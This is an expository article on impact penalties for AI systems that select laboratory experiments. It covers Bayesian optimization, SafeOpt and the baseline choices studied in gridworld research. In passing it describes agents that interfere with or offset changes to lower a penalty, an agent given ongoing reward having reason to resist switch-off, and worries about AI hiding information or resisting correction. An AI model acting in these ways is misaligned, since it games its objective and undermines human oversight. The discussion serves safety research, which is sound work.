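# Impact penalties as a backstop for unmodeled side effects of AI-proposed experiments

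## How AI systems choose experiments, and what their safety constraints leave out

An impact penalty lowers the score of an action in proportion to how much the action changes the world. AI safety researchers developed the idea mostly between 2018 and 2020 for programs that learn by trial and reward, and tested it in small simulated worlds. They hoped to discourage harmful side effects without having to list them all beforehand. The same difficulty now arises in physical laboratories, where AI systems choose which chemistry or biology experiment to run next. Designers can set limits on temperature, pressure or toxic reagents, but they cannot list every way an experiment might alter the laboratory around it. An impact penalty might serve as a backstop that catches some of the side effects these limits miss. How much it would have to catch depends on how these systems choose experiments and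 what their existing constraints guarantee.

### Self-driving laboratories

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term "self-driving laboratory" for a laboratory that selects, runs and analyses physical experiments by itself within a domain that people have defined. Software selects an experiment using a model of what the laboratory has learned so far, then translates it into a protocol that machines can follow. Robots run the protocol, instruments measure the result, and the software updates the model before selecting the next experiment. The experiment selector is the component that scores candidate experiments and recommends the next one.

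King traces this architecture to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery that its builders described in 2015. He grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5 and describes level 3, closed-loop autonomy, as work within a predefined question and experimental space. At that level, people still specify the objective, the available actions and the operational boundaries.

Automated laboratories were doing substantial work by 2026. At the A-Lab, run jointly by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix powders, bake them, scan the products with x-rays and use each result to guide the next experiment, working through the night without staff. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the lab iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments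 a week. Ginkgo Bioworks, a lab-robotics company, connected its equipment to an OpenAI agent, and the team reported in a preprint that the agent ran more than 36,000 reactions and made proteins at a cost 40 percent below a published benchmark.

At these rates, no one can evaluate each experiment before it runs. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a precursor runs out, the A-Lab's robots halt and a graduate student receives an alert. But those faults all interrupt the work, and an experiment that finishes normally but leaves residue on the equipment may not. Any protection against this has to act earlier, when the system selects the experiment.

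### Bayesian optimization

Many AI systems that choose experiments use Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best input to an unknown function in few trials. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, describe the simplest case. The experimenter chooses a list of conditions x, such as temperature, gas flow and solvent ratio, runs the experiment and gets a number y for the product's quality. The function that links x to y is unknown, so the method uses the experiments run so far to build an approximation of it, called the surrogate model.

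The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which for every untested x gives a predicted mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). It assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Close to a tested condition σ is small, and far from all of them it is large. An acquisition function then turns the two numbers into a priority for each candidate. A common choice is expected improvement, the average over the surrogate's predictions of

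max(0, f(x) − y_best),

where f(x) is the true result at x and y_best is the best result so far. A candidate that falls short of the record counts as zero, not as a loss, and this makes uncertainty attractive. Suppose the record is 0.50. One candidate has a predicted mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so it is almost sure to beat the record by a little. Another has a mean of only 0.45 but a standard deviation of 0.20. Their expected improvements come to about 0.050 and 0.057, and the selector picks the second, although it will probably do worse.

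Expected improvement leans toward conditions about which there is little data. This is useful in an ordinary search because it keeps the laboratory from testing only variations on the first decent recipe. But the calculation includes only y, so an experiment that ruins a furnace still counts as a success if y is high.

### Safe variants and what they guarantee

The standard remedy is to add constraints, which are explicit limits on named, measured quantities, and to run only experiments that the system is confident will satisfy them. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. To start, SafeOpt requires a threshold h that the measured quantity must not fall below, at least one experiment already known to be safe, and a constant L that caps how steeply the quantity can change between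 neighbouring experiments.

SafeOpt computes a confidence interval for every candidate and grows a set of certified experiments outward from the known safe ones. If a certified experiment x has a lower confidence bound ℓ(x), then another experiment x′ at distance d(x, x′) becomes certified when

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

For a pressure limit, the quantity can be the margin below the limit, in bar, so the safety threshold h is 0. If the lower bound on the margin at a tested temperature is 6 bar, and the margin shrinks by at most 2 bar per degree, SafeOpt can certify every temperature within 3 degrees as safe. More measurements narrow the confidence interval and raise the lower bound, which may expand the certified region. Within that region, SafeOpt picks the most uncertain candidate among those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the region.

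Sui and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, every experiment in the run stays at or above the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability the user accepts. They tried the method on movie recommendation and on spinal cord stimulation for injured patients, where staying at or above the threshold means that the patient can tolerate the treatment.

The first version of the algorithm protected and maximized the same quantity. A laboratory needs to treat the two separately, because the yield of a reaction has little to do with the pressure in the vessel. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended the algorithm to any number q of separate constraints, each of the form g_i(x) ≥ 0, and used it to tune the controller of a flying quadrotor. The constraint functions can be unknown at the start, but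 the method needs a measurement of each one at every run, so each experiment returns q + 1 numbers, one for performance and one for each constrained quantity.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than on paper. Its confidence intervals have a width of β times the standard deviation, and the correct β depends on a bound on how irregular the unknown function is, which practitioners can rarely derive from what they know. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) wrote in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a heuristic value instead, which voids the theorem. One of the repairs they proposed, LoSBO, drops the irregularity bound and relies for safety on the steepness limit L, which users still have to know. These problems affect how well the method protects the quantities on its list, and better statistics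 can reduce them.

### Unknown constraints and unlisted quantities

Chemists often meet constraints they cannot state in advance. A planned molecule turns out to be impossible to make, or the product is too fragile to put in the instrument. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) studies how a selector should handle such constraints. In its setting, a failed run shows only that the conditions were infeasible and gives no measurement of the objective. A second model, a classifier, learns from the record of feasible and infeasible runs to predict which conditions will fail, and the acquisition function combines that prediction with how promising the candidate is. One version multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the experiment works.

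Hickman and colleagues compared several such rules on artificial test functions and on two tasks from earlier chemistry research: designing perovskite materials with unknown stability limits, and designing inhibitors of the BCR-Abl kinase with unknown limits on what chemists can synthesize. A naive rule might give each failed run the worst score seen so far and carry on. Rules that balanced risk against promise produced more valid experiments on average than naive ones and found the best candidate at least as fast. Naive rules did about as well when only a small part of the space was infeasible.

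This method learns where the constraint boundary lies by testing settings that violate the constraints. The paper acknowledges this and assumes violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic." SafeOpt is meant for cases when violations could be catastrophic. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, by Gelbart, Snoek and Adams, had earlier addressed constraints that the experimenter does not know beforehand. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that its method also allows unsafe settings to be tested.

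Calling these constraints "unknown" can mislead, because only their values at untested conditions are unknown. *Anubis* classes its constraints as "hidden" because no researcher states them at the beginning. But when one is violated, the synthesis fails or the measurement comes back empty, which gives the classifier a data point. SafeOpt gets more information, a number for each constraint at each run. In both cases, the constrained quantity is either listed in advance or its violation is detectable in the data.

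An unmodeled side effect, as used here, is an unintended change that no explicit constraint refers to. SafeOpt's safety theorem doesn't protect against such changes. Suppose every listed quantity responds to every experiment in the same way in two laboratories, but in one of them a certain experiment also contaminates the glovebox. SafeOpt would receive the same measurements in both, compute the same intervals and recommend the same sequence of experiments. Its theorem would hold in both, so the theorem can't be what prevents the contamination. SafeOpt's habit of starting near familiar experiments may help a little, since similar procedures often have similar side effects, but the algorithm has no way to tell when expanding further would cause an unlisted one.

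SafeOpt's theory has a second gap of the same kind. Sui and colleagues consider only settings in which "decisions do not cause state transitions," so an experiment returns a number and leaves the laboratory unchanged. This assumption allows simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees, and it is reasonable for movie recommendations, but it excludes experiments that change what later experiments can do. Once a residue alters how the equipment behaves, earlier measurements no longer describe the laboratory, and even the quantities listed in the safety constraints are no longer protected.

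Recent work on laboratory safety models changing conditions. *Safe-SDL* (2026) describes the laboratory by a state vector of temperatures, pressures, positions, material inventories and environmental conditions, and defines safe operation as the region where every constraint function c_i is at or below zero. If a command would take the state outside that region, a controller changes the command as little as it can to keep the state inside. This handles dynamics far better than SafeOpt does, but designers still have to write the constraints, and a hazard they haven't thought of has no c_i. *Safe-SDL* notes that a trained chemist recognizes the signs of a runaway reaction, and that designers must build such tacit knowledge explicitly into an autonomous system.

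### Selectors that predict and do not pursue

A different kind of selector might get around the list. Much of the worry about AI systems in laboratories is that they might pursue goals, and hide information or resist correction if this served those goals. A non-agentic selector is designed to predict what experiments would do and recommend some of them, without pursuing any goal through its actions. The best-known such design is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their suggestions for keeping agency from emerging include using a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world and restricting the system to counterfactual queries, which are questions about hypothetical cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this as an architectural bet, in which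 growth in capability should go into explanation and calibrated prediction rather than open-ended agency.

A later, more formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), requires that training be "consequence-invariant". The Predictor learns only from a fixed body of data and prior assumptions, and training doesn't reward or penalize it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Any agency the overall system needs goes into separate code that people can audit, including a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or carries out an action, the Predictor estimates how likely doing so is to cause a specified harm. If the estimated log-odds of harm exceed those for abstaining by more than a set threshold, the system withholds the answer or action, and a safe fallback can take over.

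A self-driving laboratory meets this standard only loosely. Its surrogate model is trained for accuracy and gets no reward for a high yield, which fits the spirit of the proposal. But its data are not fixed, because they come from experiments that the selector chose, so the system's own recommendations shape what the model learns next. This seems harmless for a Gaussian process fitted to a few hundred syntheses, but less obviously so for a large model that proposes experiments across a whole research programme.

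The 2025 proposal also has one Scientist AI generate candidate experiments and another, more powerful one assess their safety. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves limits on what an external filter can do to make an untrustworthy model safe, and argues that these limits also apply to the two-model arrangement. A defender could reply that a Scientist AI is trustworthy by design, so the proof does not apply, but then it is unclear why the proposer needs a second system to check it. This objection is fair when the concern is deception. It is weaker when the concern is honest error, because a trustworthy proposer can still overlook something that a stronger model may notice.

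Unmodeled side effects are honest mistakes. An experiment can contaminate a glovebox without any person or machine intending it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harms from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and their guarantee covers only what a careful reasoner could anticipate from the available data. The guardrail also needs a specified harm to assess. *AI Safety* (2026) gives it the broad task of estimating likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before any consequential action, but someone still has to decide what counts as a harm. A designer could ask something very general, such as whether an experiment would make it harder to do other things in the laboratory later, but that would be measuring impact instead of listing harms.

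### The general form of an impact penalty

The literature on impact penalties comes from reinforcement learning and uses its terms. A state is a description of everything the model records about the situation at one moment. For a laboratory, this might include temperatures, stocks, the condition of each instrument and the residue in each vessel. An action is something the system can do next, here either running a particular experiment or doing nothing, which is called the no-op. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a state is the total reward the system could expect from then on if it acted as well as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

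Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the same complaint about lists. Constraints work well, they argue, if the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. Penalizing every possible disruption by name, or defining disruption through preselected features, can be sufficient in a narrow range of environments, but it takes a great deal of human input and is unlikely to scale to complex ones. Their alternative is to compare the state after an action with a reference state, the baseline, and to charge for the difference. Carried over to experiment selection, the general form is

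penalized score = score − λ · d(resulting state; baseline).

The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty weight λ (Krakovna and colleagues write β) sets how much expected benefit one unit of deviation cancels. The impact penalty is the product of λ and d. The baseline might be the state before the experiment or the state that would have followed if no experiment had been run, and the choice of baseline affects the results a good deal.

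Two examples in their paper show why they prefer a penalty to a constraint. In one, an agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. A constraint that forbids irreversible change would save the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty of suitable size, the agent would walk around the vase, which takes only a second or two longer, but would still break the eggs, because it can't make the omelette otherwise. Laboratory work also requires irreversible changes. Every synthesis uses up reagents, so a selector under a strict ban on such changes could hardly recommend any experiments.

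A large enough score can always outweigh a penalty, whereas SafeOpt, when its assumptions hold, limits the probability of a violation no matter how attractive the experiment looks. A penalty is therefore a poor replacement for an explicit constraint such as a pressure limit, and it makes sense to apply the explicit constraints first and use the penalty to rank the experiments that pass. The penalty also covers only differences that the model can represent, so a change in something the state leaves out is not penalized.

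### A running example

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A crystallization bench can make 20 different materials. Its selector has explicit constraints on temperature, pressure and listed toxic reagents. It scores each candidate's expected scientific benefit from 0 to 1, and it has three options.

| Option | Score | Within all explicit constraints? | Chance of losing 5 of the 20 materials |
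|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 0.6 | Yes | None |
| Experiment B | 0.9 | Yes | 30% |
| Leave the bench idle | 0 | Yes | None |

The danger in B comes from seed crystals, tiny fragments that can start crystallization in any solution they fall into and give the growing solid their own form. If B spreads them around the bench, they get into later batches, and 5 of the 20 materials can no longer be made there because their solutions now solidify as something else. Temperature and pressure stay normal throughout, and B uses no toxic reagents. B also succeeds and delivers its 0.9, so a classifier like the one in *Anubis* would label it feasible.

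With explicit constraints alone, the selector recommends B. A penalty changes the scores to 0.6 − λ·d(A) for A and 0.9 − λ·d(B) for B, so the selector prefers A when λ·(d(B) − d(A)) is greater than 0.3. If λ is very large, any experiment with a measurable effect on the bench scores below zero, and the selector recommends leaving the bench idle.

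## Comparing an experiment with a baseline state

The same experiment can look harmless or harmful depending on which state serves as the baseline. The baseline represents what would happen by default, which may be bad. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes using the baseline to filter out bad outcomes that the system did not cause. If a freezer was going to fail overnight anyway, the selector should not penalize an experiment for the thawed samples. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes this kind of baseline, which is used to measure impact, from the reference values that other researchers use to judge how well a system performs.

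### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compared three candidate baselines in 2018 and 2019. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the system began work. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the system had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the system had taken its earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step.

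Suppose a selector takes over the crystallization bench on Monday and runs four experiments by Thursday. On Wednesday a colleague empties a shared bottle of solvent. On Friday the selector considers a fifth experiment. In the starting state, the bottle is full and the vessels are clean. In the inaction state, the vessels are also clean, but the bottle is empty because the colleague would have used the solvent anyway. In the stepwise inaction state, the bottle is empty and the vessels hold any residue left by the four experiments. A starting-state penalty would therefore count the missing solvent and the old residue against the fifth experiment, and an inaction penalty would count the old residue. A stepwise inaction penalty would count only the effects of the fifth experiment itself.

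Using the starting state as the baseline requires only a good record of Monday morning. The other two baselines describe a world that never existed, so the selector has to predict them with a model.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The simplest form of stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will fall off the end and break two steps later. The vase is still intact right after that action, so the penalty is small. When the vase breaks, the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The vase breaks in that baseline too, so the agent never receives a penalty for breaking it.

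The remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the system does nothing more. The penalty calculation runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the baseline state, then compares the two. The vase breaks only in the first rollout, so the calculation penalizes the action that put it on the belt.

The designer still has to decide which moments of the two futures to compare. The original version of attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method that penalizes changes in how well a set of auxiliary goals could be achieved, used a single later moment and so missed anything that happened afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use every moment and give later ones less weight. If V_k measures how easily the system could still reach some particular state after k idle steps, the value of a rollout is

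(1 − γ)(V_0 + γV_1 + γ²V_2 + …),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights fade, and the factor 1 − γ makes them add up to 1. The penalty depends on the difference between the values of the two rollouts.

Suppose an experiment on the crystallization bench leaves an open dish of solution behind. On the third day the dish dries out, air currents spread seed crystals, and the bench can no longer make one of its materials. V is 1 in both rollouts until then. From k = 3 onward, it is 0 in the rollout with the dish and 1 in the other. With γ = 0.9 and one step per day, the difference is γ³, about 0.73, so the delayed loss counts nearly three quarters as much as an immediate one. If the dish took 20 days to dry, the loss would count only about 0.12 as much. Corrosion and slow cross-contamination therefore require a γ close to 1 and a simulation that stays accurate over weeks.

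A rollout also assumes that the system does nothing after the action being evaluated. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can choose to jump but cannot plan its landing. Similarly, if laboratory robots always quench a reaction after an hour, the simulation would leave it unquenched, and the experiment would be penalized for an accident that nobody intends to allow. The paper suggests simulating the system's actual policy after the action. A simpler option for a laboratory is to write the quench and the washing into the protocol, so that they count as part of the candidate experiment. This does not help when doing nothing is itself dangerous, because the baseline rollout then contains an accident too.

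### The sushi and vase experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Their agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it after every move. It trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 training runs with different random seeds. They used a perfect model of the world to get the outcome of every no-op.

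The researchers combined each baseline with three deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it has become to reach the baseline state. Relative reachability averages how much harder other states have become to reach. Attainable utility, the measure used in AUP, tracks changes in how much reward the agent could earn on other goals. Some variants penalized only losses, while others penalized any change. Discounted variants also penalized delay in reaching a state, while others considered only whether it could be reached at all. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score hidden from the agent, with 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unsafe one.

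In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the agent knocked the dish off and scored 0 under both relative reachability and attainable utility. Eating the sushi cannot be undone, so a penalty for differences from the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop the person from eating it. Preventing a change that would have happened anyway in order to lower the penalty is called interference. Unreachability avoided interference only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its maximum throughout. With either inaction baseline, all the measures produced scores close to the best possible.

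The vase world has a similar belt with a vase on it, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off before it falls and breaks. The episode lasts 20 steps, so the agent has time left after the rescue. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline penalizes the agent at every remaining step because the vase is intact. The agent can stop these penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its points. Undoing an action's effects to lower the penalty is called offsetting. Most of the measures that penalize reversible changes led to offsetting. The exception was the discounted, losses-only variant of attainable utility, which avoided it some of the time, and the researchers suspected that its learning had not converged. Measures that penalize only permanent losses always avoided offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible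 and so brought no penalty.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference under relative reachability and attainable utility | No offsetting |
| Inaction | No interference | Offsetting under most measures that penalize reversible changes |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

Stepwise inaction passed both tests. It penalizes each change once, at the step that causes it, so putting the vase back does not cancel the earlier penalty.

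An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Neither world contains much for a penalty to prevent, so they test whether the penalty itself causes bad behaviour. A third world, with a box that the agent could push into a corner, tested whether the penalties prevent a real side effect. The failures are convincing because the starting-state baseline failed in the sushi world even with the best of the eight weights tried. The successes are weaker evidence that a penalty would work in a laboratory, where no one has a hidden score for choosing the weight or a perfect model of what would happen if the robots stood still.

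### When undoing an effect is desirable

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues turned against stepwise inaction. In their counterexample, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. An inaction rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then, and closing the door afterward doesn't reduce that penalty. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase broken, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, which compares the result with the state that would have followed if the agent had never acted. In that state the agent is still at home and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

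That recommendation brings back the problem of the rescued vase. They argue that the two cases differ in whether the effect belongs to the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its consequences, whereas saving the vase on the belt was the whole purpose. They propose to build this distinction into the task reward by rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains accomplished, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back.

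Lindner and colleagues give three objections. First, a reward large enough to deter offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent seek out those states and accept whatever side effects come with them. Second, many tasks have no clear end state and give reward gradually. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem" and that the field needs a new baseline. They sketch one that uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, and lets the agent undo any effect except those that follow from reaching the goal. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal.

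The second objection applies to much laboratory work. A search for a better catalyst, for example, produces its benefit over many runs and has no final state. The third objection is weak when the selector only ranks experiments and receives no reward while it waits.

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which a system plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for the same length of time. The system then has a reason to close the door within that planning window. Naiff and Goel think some undesirable offsetting within a short window may be tolerable, whereas reversing changes made long ago could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. The comparison still misses effects that arrive after the window.

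Much of the later work keeps the stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it does not penalize one action repeatedly and always assigns doing nothing a penalty of zero. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) rank software agents' candidate actions by their score minus a weighted deviation from a cautious action, such as doing nothing, at the same step.

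### Ranking one experiment at a time

A selector that ranks single experiments is simpler than the agents in these gridworlds. It does not plan a second move, so it cannot collect a benefit now and undo the result later. Offsetting cannot occur if the comparison is between running one experiment and running none.

Interference can happen in a single step, so a system that only ranks experiments can still favor it. Suppose a colleague will use up a shared reagent this afternoon, leaving the bench unable to make 2 of its 20 materials until new stock arrives. Experiment A scores 0.6 and has no effect on this. A new candidate, C, scores 0.55 and happens to keep the reagent cabinet sealed all day, so the colleague cannot get in. Let the deviation be the share of the 20 materials that the bench could make in the baseline state but cannot make this evening, and let the penalty weight λ be 5. With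 the starting-state baseline, A is penalized 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for the colleague's work and ends at 0.1, while C has no penalty and ranks first with 0.55. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the reagent is gone from the baseline state too, so neither experiment is penalized and A ranks first, 0.6 to 0.55.

The same thing can happen without a colleague. Stock solutions age, powders absorb water from the air, and cultures grow, so a penalty measured from the starting state favours experiments that chill, seal or sterilize whatever would otherwise have changed. An experiment that prevents an unwelcome change may deserve credit, but that credit belongs in its score, where somebody has decided that the change is bad.

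The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues formally defines interference in a way that can also be used to check a ranking. There is an incentive to interfere if any policy does better than the baseline policy when the task reward is removed and only the impact term is left. For a selector, the check is to set every scientific score to zero and see whether idling ranks first. With the starting-state baseline it does not, because idling lets the colleague into the cabinet and ends at −0.5, while C ends at 0. With stepwise inaction, idling always has a deviation of zero, and no experiment can have less.

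The inaction baseline passes this check only before any experiments have been run. By Friday, the four earlier experiments have moved the bench away from the state it would otherwise be in, and idling leaves it there. A candidate that reverses some of their effects, such as dissolving Tuesday's crystals to recover a scarce reagent, would then rank above idling even if it had no scientific benefit. Offsetting can therefore occur across days, with one experiment causing an effect and a later one undoing it, even though the selector never planned them together.

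Krakovna and colleagues proved that their method, whose baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, creates no incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, where the same action always has the same result. Chance makes the comparison harder. In their example, a person enters a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should leave the person alone in that one case and keep the vase safe in the other nine, so it needs to compare with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the occasion with the same random numbers, but they found it unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

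A selector that scores experiments beforehand can partly avoid the difficulty by comparing forecasts. If a solution has a 10% chance of crystallizing overnight when the bench is idle and a 12% chance when the experiment runs, the penalty counts only the extra 2 percentage points. Lindner and colleagues recommend using probabilities rather than single imagined histories for a similar reason, although as of 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did this.

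The problem of the opened door depends on what counts as one experiment. If the protocol includes the clean-up, the selector can compare B followed by a wash with B alone, and the washed version has the smaller deviation. If the wash is a separate candidate proposed after B has finished, it has no scientific score, and the selector compares it with idling, which scores zero. A measure that counts only losses gives the wash no penalty, so the two tie, but a measure that counts any change ranks the wash below leaving the residue.

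### Whole campaigns

Some systems propose a whole campaign, a planned series of experiments. If the selector scores the campaign as one unit and compares it with running nothing, the stepwise baseline for that unit is the inaction baseline for the whole series. Both desirable and undesirable offsetting can then occur again. A campaign that ends by washing the vessels has a lower deviation than one that does not, which is what the laboratory wants. But if the purpose is to grow a crystal from a scarce reagent, and the campaign is scored when an instrument measures the crystal's size, dissolving the crystal afterwards also lowers the deviation because it recovers the reagent. The deviation measure doesn't distinguish between these two endings, so someone has to state that the crystal is a product to keep. This is easier for a laboratory than for a general-purpose agent because a protocol usually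 names its product.

Another proposal makes the total penalty depend on where a series of experiments ends. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, tested such a penalty in gridworlds and found that it could prevent side effects while still letting the agent finish its task. In Naiff and Goel's summary, the penalty for moving from step t to step t+1 is γ·d_{t+1} − d_t, where d_t is the deviation from the baseline at step t. When γ is 1 and the series starts at the baseline, the intermediate terms cancel and the penalties add up to d_T, the deviation at the end. *All's Well That Ends Well* proves in general that the size of the total penalty depends only on the final impact. Under this rule, a laboratory could make a temporary mess without adding to its total penalty if it cleaned up before the campaign ended. The formula also rewards any step that reduces the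 deviation, so it would still reward dissolving the crystal.

Planning over several steps can also give a system an incentive to limit its own later abilities and so reduce later penalties. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the underlying inconsistency to penalties, such as AUP's, that depend on what the agent could achieve by acting as well as possible. A different baseline would not remove the inconsistency, because resetting the baseline at every step is not its cause.

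Returning to single experiments and stepwise inaction avoids the offsetting but lets small impacts accumulate. If the deviation is the expected share of the 20 materials that an experiment puts out of reach, and λ is again 5, then experiment B, with its 30% chance of losing 5 materials, has a deviation of 0.3 × 5/20 = 0.075 and a penalty of 0.375. This lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.525, so the selector chooses A. But a routine experiment with a score of 0.2 and a 5% chance of putting one more material out of reach has a deviation of only 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.0125, which leaves a score of 0.1875. If nothing better is available, the selector recommends such an experiment every time. After 200 runs, the bench has lost an average of 10 of its 20 materials, compared with an expected loss of 1.5 from B.

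This may be the right choice. The 200 runs bring a total score of 40 and incur 2.5 in penalties, so the campaign was worthwhile if 0.25 is the right penalty for each lost material. It becomes a mistake when the tenth loss does more harm than the first, perhaps because the remaining materials can no longer replace the missing ones. A fixed penalty per unit of deviation ignores this. Adding up the scores may also overstate the benefit, since the two-hundredth routine experiment probably yields less information than the first. And if a model cannot detect a 5% risk, it will enter the risk as zero, so the selector will apply no penalty for any of the losses. In a campaign the size of Ginkgo's, with its 36,000 reactions, far smaller risks per run would be enough to cause the same losses.

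Using an inaction baseline, the state the bench would be in if the selector had never acted, does not fix this when the selector simply ranks its options. After 199 runs, the materials already lost add the same penalty to idling as to running another experiment, so the ranking still depends only on the small amount the two-hundredth run would add. But the baseline does let a laboratory track the total change, and stop the campaign or ask a person to review it when that total passes a limit.

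## What "doing nothing" means in a physical laboratory

Both inaction baselines depend on the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues assume has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. That effect is clear enough in a gridworld, where an agent that is off stands still and nobody takes over its job. But when a laboratory turns off its experiment selector for a night, the robots may stand idle, or the staff may load a run of their own. And once a reaction is under way, shutting down can be the most dangerous option.

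### Before a run

Suppose the crystallization bench has a free slot tonight. The no-op could mean leaving the bench idle. It could mean the routine run that the staff would load if the selector made no recommendation, which fits the definition by Krakovna and colleagues more literally. It could also mean a chemist doing the proposed experiment by hand, as might happen in a laboratory that had never installed a selector. This third reading is closer to an earlier definition by Armstrong and Levinstein, which Krakovna and colleagues cite, in which inaction means that nobody ever turns the system on. Lindner and colleagues note that a passive system can differ from an absent one because its presence can influence the environment. For example, a laboratory that bought a robotic bench may have removed the fume hood where people used to do the same work.

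The choice of no-op changes the penalty. In the running example, experiment B scores 0.9 but has a 30% chance of removing 5 of the bench's 20 materials. Experiment A scores 0.6 and carries no such risk, whether a robot or a person does it. Suppose the routine run has a 10% chance of the same loss, and a chemist doing B by hand has a 40% chance. Let the deviation be the expected share of the 20 materials that an experiment removes beyond what the no-op would remove, with a minimum of zero. With a penalty weight λ of 5, the scores are as follows.

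| Meaning of the no-op | Materials B loses beyond the no-op, on average | Penalty on B | B's final score | A's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle bench | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.6 |
| Routine run | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| Chemist doing the same experiment | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The selector recommends A if the no-op is an idle bench and B if it is either of the others, although neither experiment has changed. The recommendation switches between the first two rows because the deviation can't fall below zero, so A gets no credit for being safer than the routine run. If the penalty could be negative, A would gain 0.125 and lead again, 0.725 to 0.65. A measure that counts any change would instead subtract 0.125 from A for being cleaner than usual.

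Comparing each experiment with the same experiment run by a chemist isolates the effect of automation. This helps a laboratory decide who should run an experiment that people have already approved. It is a poor way to choose between experiments, because each one has its own baseline. Experiment B would receive no penalty, even though it may use up a quarter of the bench's materials.

An idle bench seems the better no-op for screening, although the routine run is what would really happen. Using the routine run makes the penalty depend on how careful the laboratory already is, so riskier experiments would pass in a sloppy laboratory. The drawback of an idle bench is that every experiment is also penalized for ordinary wear, such as used solvent and another round of washing. If all the candidates cause about the same wear, this lowers their scores about equally and matters only when the selector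 compares them with idling.

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where an idle baseline can fail to prevent harm. An AI system earns reward for the plant's production rate and pays a penalty for the mass of waste, compared with a plant that is not operating. Some reactions give off harmless gases, and others toxic ones. The system has a reason to pick whichever reaction makes the least waste for its output, even if most of that waste is toxic. A very large λ shuts the plant, and a smaller one leaves the risk in place. The problem is the deviation measure, which counts the mass of the waste but doesn't account for its toxicity. Using last month's production as the baseline wouldn't help, because a switch from 10 kilograms of harmless waste to 6 kilograms of toxic waste would still count as an improvement.

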